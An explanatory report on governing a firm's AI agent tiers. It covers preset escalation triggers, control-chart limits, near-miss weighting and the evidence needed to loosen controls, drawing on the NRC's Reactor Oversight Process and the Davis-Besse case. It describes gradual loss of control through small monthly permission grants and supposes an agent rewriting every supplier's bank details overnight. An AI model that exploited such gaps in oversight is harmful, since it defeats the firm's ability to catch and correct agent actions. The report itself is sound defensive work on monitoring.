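Some harms build up without any event that a person could log. Carlucci and colleagues warn that people could lose control of a company's systems gradually, because reviewers check each change to the code but not the combined effect of many changes. The firm might grant its middle-tier agents one small permission a month. After a year, the agents might be able to both change a supplier's bank details and release the payment. No control would have failed, so the firm would have no near miss to record.

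To find this kind of drift, the firm needs to measure the state of its controls as well as events. Each quarter it could record everything its agents can do, the share of their changes that a person reads, and how long each review takes, then compare these with the assumptions in its safety argument.

Other harms affect many people so slightly that few of them complain. Abraham and colleagues want harms assigned to their six phases by experts who combine incident data with their own knowledge. Experts might call a harm "endemic and unmitigated", for example, if it has settled at a high level and nobody has managed to reduce it. This helps them avoid mistaking a flat event rate for a safe one. Abraham and colleagues accept that analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently. The firm could give its experts better evidence by checking a random sample of customers' bills for small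 errors, including those of customers who have never complained.

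## Changing the controls and checking the effect

Once the firm has comparable rates for its tiers, it has to decide which results would justify changing a control, and it should do this before it sees the quarter's figures. A trigger is a result, chosen in advance, that commits the firm to a particular response, such as a review or a pause.

### Why triggers should come before the data

A manager who sees the figures first can choose a limit to suit them. If the middle tier has 55 events, its manager can argue that only 60 would be worrying. People who want stricter controls can search the figures for anything that looks bad. Suppose the firm tracks four measures in each of three tiers, and each of the 12 results has a one-in-20 chance of looking unusual when nothing has changed. If the results vary independently, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look unusual.

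Preset triggers are most useful when the response is expensive. In 2001 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asked operators of certain reactors to check for cracked tubes by the end of the year or justify waiting. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant wanted to wait until a refuelling stop in March 2002. The NRC drafted a shutdown order, then agreed to wait until mid-February, and gave no rationale for more than a year. After the shutdown, the owner found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving the cooling water contained only by a thin lining that was not designed to hold the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down.

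In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes "if-then" triggers for public bodies that use AI. If certain patterns of incidents, new capabilities or signs of misuse emerge, stricter access limits, independent review, closer human oversight or suspension would follow automatically. Officials would also review incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in how independently the systems work every three or six months. Xavier hasn't tested the framework and gives no numerical limits, so a firm that adopts it has to set its own.

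### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

The NRC has used preset triggers since 2000, in a scheme called the Reactor Oversight Process. Plant operators report a set of performance indicators every quarter, and NRC inspectors add their own findings. NRC's *ROP Framework* explains that each result gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red, as its importance for safety rises. The colours determine how closely the NRC oversees the plant. The NRC (2026) sets out the current rules in its inspection manual:

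| Level | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Routine inspections |
| 2 | White results, but nothing worse | An extra inspection of how the operator explained and fixed the problem |
| 3 | One yellow result | A wider inspection, including how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | A broad inspection, a review of safety culture and written commitments to improve |
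| 5 | The NRC loses confidence that the operator can run the plant safely | A shutdown order |

A white finding doesn't move a plant to level 2 if the operator identified the problem itself, which gives operators a reason to look for their own faults. NRC staff can depart from the preset response, but they must discuss any departure in the plant's annual assessment letter. The firm could copy both rules and let only someone outside the tier's management overrule a trigger.

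NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency chose its limits. One indicator counts unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year. A plant is green with up to 3 shutdowns, white with more than 3, yellow with more than 6 and red with more than 25. The NRC generally set the white limit so that about 95% of plants would be green. For the other limits, it used risk models to find how many shutdowns would raise the yearly chance of core damage by one in 100,000 (yellow) and one in 10,000 (red). The white limit is therefore based on how plants usually perform, and the yellow and red limits on added risk. The firm could likewise set one limit for an unusual number of events and another for an unacceptable expected loss.

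Some industry representatives objected to an NRC indicator that counted manual reactor shutdowns against the plant, because operators might hesitate to shut a reactor down. The NRC tested a replacement for six months but kept the original, partly because the replacement would probably have missed some shutdowns. The firm has a similar problem in its high tier, where an approver's refusal can count as a near miss. An approver who fears setting off a trigger might approve a doubtful action.

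### Whether the nuclear scheme works

The scheme has made the NRC's responses more predictable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* compares it favourably with the previous system, which rated each reactor only about once every two years. That system could put a plant on a watch list but required little beyond observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly 8 of the system's last 10 years.

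The evidence that the scheme detects declining safety early is weaker. When the NRC tested the first indicators on 17 reactors it had already rated, the indicators could generally separate poor plants from superior ones but were worse at identifying average ones. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) covers 2001 to 2005, when 79 of 103 plants received extra oversight at some point. About 97% of inspection findings were green, and fewer than 1% of more than 30,000 indicator reports fell outside the acceptable range. GAO concluded that the scheme could be more effective at catching early signs of decline.

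Davis-Besse had only green ratings from the start of the scheme until the owner found the hole. Its unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but the NRC didn't pursue the increase aggressively because the limit was 1 gallon a minute. The NRC also inspected the plant less because it regarded the owner as a good performer. A good rating can sustain itself, since fewer inspections tend to find fewer problems.

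According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of 95 reactors still had the top rating for 2025, and the other five had the second. That could mean that nearly all plants are safe, or that the limits are too generous to reveal differences between them. The NRC expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning from its indicators.

### A trigger for the middle tier

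A limit based on Davis-Besse's own history would have flagged the leak, which had at least doubled. The firm can set such limits with a control chart, a method from factory quality control that compares each new count with the range that chance normally produces.

The middle tier records about 10 events per 100,000 tasks, so the firm expects 40 events in a quarter with 400,000 tasks. If events follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation, or sigma, is the square root of the expected count. The usual limit is three sigma above the expected count:

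limit = expected events + 3 × √(expected events)

Here that gives 40 + 3 × 6.3 = 59 events. If nothing has changed, the tier will exceed 59 in about one of every 500 quarters.

The limit has to rise with use, but less than proportionally, because chance variation grows more slowly than the expected number of events. If the tier handles 800,000 tasks, the firm expects 80 events, and the limit is 80 + 3 × 8.9 = 107. If the firm kept the limit at 59, the tier would exceed it almost every quarter without becoming any riskier, and doubling the limit to 118 would be too lenient.

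The firm should calculate the expected count from at least a year of data. A single quarter with 40 events is compatible with a true average of about 29 to 54, while four such quarters narrow the range to between 34 and 47. If events cluster, the limit should be higher. With as much clustering as Abraham and colleagues found in deepfake incidents, it would be about 66.

Three-sigma limits avoid most false alarms but miss some real changes. If the event rate rose by 50%, the firm would expect 60 events a quarter, and the count would exceed the upper limit of 59 only about half the time. The chance of at least one alarm within two quarters would be about 77%. The firm should also check any quarter with fewer than 21 events (40 − 19), because the logging may have failed.

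### One grave near miss

Suppose a middle-tier agent rewrites every supplier's bank details overnight. Only a chance outage at the bank stops the next morning's payments, and a clerk notices the changes before the system recovers. This near miss raises a normal quarter's count from 40 events to 41, well below the limit of 59. But the firm could have lost more than £1 million, level 5 on its severity scale, and no control worked. If the firm weighted its near misses as nuclear regulators weight precursors, this one could outweigh all the others.

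Counting only incidents wouldn't solve the problem. The firm expects about one incident a quarter in the high tier, so the three-sigma limit is 1 + 3 = 4, and the firm wouldn't review anything until a fifth incident occurred in the same quarter.

The firm therefore needs a second trigger that doesn't depend on the count. It could review any near miss with a worst credible severity of level 5, and any at level 4 that only luck stopped. Under a similar NRC rule, a single red result puts a plant at level 4 on the NRC's own scale, even if all its other results are green.

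Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of AI event without waiting for confirmed harm: helping someone with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. Their argument for acting early depends on three conditions:

- there is little time to intervene;
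- severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

The third condition often won't hold inside a firm that can see its own payments. The first two are still good reasons for an internal review, which takes far fewer resources than an international alert.

### Choosing a response

A trigger should start a review quickly, but reviewers shouldn't assume that the tier has become more dangerous. They should first check whether the firm is simply recording a larger share of events.

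The reviewer can then look for the patterns described earlier, such as events clustered at the boundary between two tiers. The table gives possible responses for the middle tier.

| What the review finds | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents got past the same control | Fix that control | Compare new bank details with the bank's own records |
| One type of task causes most of the harm | Move that use to another tier | Require human approval for changes to bank details |
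| Events cluster just below a limit | Redraw the boundary | Lower the $100 limit for customer credits |
| Severe harm could recur before a fix is ready | Pause | Remove the agents' permission to edit bank details |
| Nobody can tell what caused the rise | Improve detection first | Audit a random sample and log more of each task |

Fixing one control usually takes the least work because the rest of the tier stays unchanged. Moving a use to another tier adds to that tier's workload. If changes to bank details account for 10,000 tasks a quarter, moving them to the high tier would raise its workload from 20,000 approvals to 30,000. The firm would need more approvers to avoid approval fatigue.

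The firm should start by improving detection only if it can tolerate the harm that might occur in the meantime. After a grave near miss, it should pause the dangerous permission before investigating. The pause can be narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training or evaluations in 2026 while they added safeguards. The firm should decide in advance what would end a pause.

### Why loosening a control needs more evidence

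Wrongly tightening a control wastes the firm's money and staff time until someone reverses the decision, but wrongly loosening one may cause an irreversible loss. One incident can also show that a control has a gap, whereas showing that a tier is safe requires a long record without incidents.

The NRC also makes it harder to leave a stricter level than to enter one. If an indicator turns white and returns to green the next quarter, the plant stays at level 2 until it passes the extra inspection. A plant at level 4 also has to meet its written commitments, and the NRC notes that real improvement typically takes more than several quarters. The NRC can continue some of the extra oversight for up to two years after that.

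The rule of three shows how long a clean record has to be. Suppose each task has a chance p of causing an incident, independently of the others. The chance of no incidents in n tasks is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the firm sets this chance to 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time. This is called a 95% upper bound. (The earlier requirement of 370,000 clean tasks for a rate below 1 per 100,000 came from a stricter 97.5% bound, which uses 3.7 instead of 3.)

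Suppose the firm will relax the high tier's approval step only if it can show fewer than 5 incidents per 100,000 tasks. It needs 3 ÷ 0.00005 = 60,000 tasks without an incident, or nine months' work. If it records only 80% of incidents, it needs 60,000 ÷ 0.8 = 75,000 tasks, or almost a year's work. If it records 20%, as in an earlier example, it needs 300,000 tasks, or nearly four years' work.

Even then, the record applies only to agents working with the approval step in place. Before removing that step, the firm also has to know how many harmful actions the approver stopped.

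The firm should also choose the starting date in advance. A tier that averages one recorded incident a quarter has a 5% chance of three clean quarters in a row from any given date. But it has about a 48% chance of such a run at some point in five years, so a manager who keeps looking may well find one. A safe tier can also fail the test. If its true rate is 2 incidents per 100,000 tasks, it has about a 70% chance of an incident within 60,000 tasks. To plan for this, the firm could allow one incident in about 95,000 tasks, which gives the same upper bound as none in 60,000.

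A model update may restart the count, because the old model's record gives little evidence about new kinds of mistake. If the firm replaces its model every six months, the high tier completes only 40,000 tasks with each version, and even with a clean record the firm can't show a rate below 7.5 per 100,000. The firm could decide in advance that a small update keeps the old count if the new version does as well as the old one on planted tests, while a new model starts from zero.

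### A large reduction in nuclear inspections

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a plan to inspect plants less (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The plan cuts direct inspection hours by 38%, a figure that includes some changes the commissioners had already approved. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) supports the plan with 25 years of data. The yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60%, and unplanned shutdowns since 2020 were about half as frequent as in the scheme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.

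NRC staff relied less on the number of minor inspection findings, which depends partly on how much inspectors look for them. That number reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose again. The firm should be similarly cautious about loosening a control when staff report fewer events, and should give more weight to random audits.

But the plants improved under the old inspections, so the data don't show how they will perform with 38% fewer hours. NRC staff acknowledge that they can't calculate exactly how many hours the trends justify. The data also weren't the only reason for the cut. Congress had told the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and the president had ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

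The commissioners did arrange a check on one part of the plan by requiring staff to review the new engineering inspections 24 months after they begin, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency needs time and data for such a review. NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) shows that the agency suspended some self-assessments and gave itself a red rating on completion of routine inspections, which it attributes to a government shutdown.

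### Checking whether a change worked

Suppose the firm improves the validation check in its middle tier, and incidents drop from 12 in one quarter to 6 in the next, with the same number of tasks. If the change had no effect, each of the 18 incidents was equally likely to occur in either quarter. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction, would then be about 24% (the two-sided p-value), so chance could easily explain the drop.

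The result is compatible with anything from an 85% fall in the incident rate to a 44% rise, so it doesn't show that the new check is useless. With 12 incidents in the first quarter, the second quarter would need 3 or fewer for the p-value to drop below the usual 5% cut-off. If the firm compared the full year before the change with the year after it, a fall from 48 incidents to 24 would have a p-value below 1%.

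A before-and-after comparison is especially misleading when a trigger prompted the change. If the middle tier reached 62 events by chance alone, the expected count for the next quarter would be 40, a fall of 35%, even if the firm did nothing. The firm should compare the new count with the long-run average, not with the quarter that set off the trigger.

Moving a use between tiers can also make rates fall without preventing any events. If the 10,000 changes to bank details cause 6 recorded events a quarter, moving them to the high tier before adding any control can lower a tier's rate, but the changes will still cause those events.

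| | Middle tier before | Middle tier after | High tier before | High tier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400,000 | 390,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Recorded events | 40 | 34 | 20 | 26 |
| Events per 100,000 tasks | 10 | 8.7 | 100 | 87 |

Both rates fall because the changes to bank details are riskier than the average middle-tier task but less risky than the average high-tier one. The two tiers still have 60 events in total. To avoid this error, the firm can recalculate the old rates with the new boundary, using the task types in its log.

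A staged rollout is the first of three better ways to test a change. The firm introduces the new check in one office at a time, in random order. It can then compare offices with and without the check in the same quarter, so a new model or a busy season affects both groups. A staged rollout also limits the damage if the new check is faulty. However, the comparison is slow because each office has few incidents.

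Parallel groups give a cleaner comparison. The firm could randomly assign half its suppliers to the new check and keep the old one for the rest. If the new check halves incidents, the firm would expect about 24 in one group and 12 in the other after a year. That split has a p-value of about 7%, so the experiment may need more than a year. The experiment also leaves half the suppliers on the old check, which is hard to justify if the firm already has good evidence that the new one is better.

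Planted test cases give the fastest answer. If the old check stops 140 of 200 planted changes to bank details and the new one stops 180, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the cases cover only mistakes someone thought of, and they don't show how much legitimate work the new check blocks unless the firm also includes valid changes. A sensible order is planted cases first, then a staged rollout, and then a year of real incidents.

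Better detection can make an effective change look harmful. Suppose the new check reduces the middle tier's actual events from 100 a quarter to 70, but also logs every edit it rejects, which raises the recorded share from 40% to 90%. Recorded events rise from 40 to 63 and set off the trigger, even though the tier has become safer. The firm can find out whether the recorded share has changed by running the same random audit before and after the change. It should then reset the expected count to 63, which gives a new limit of about 87.
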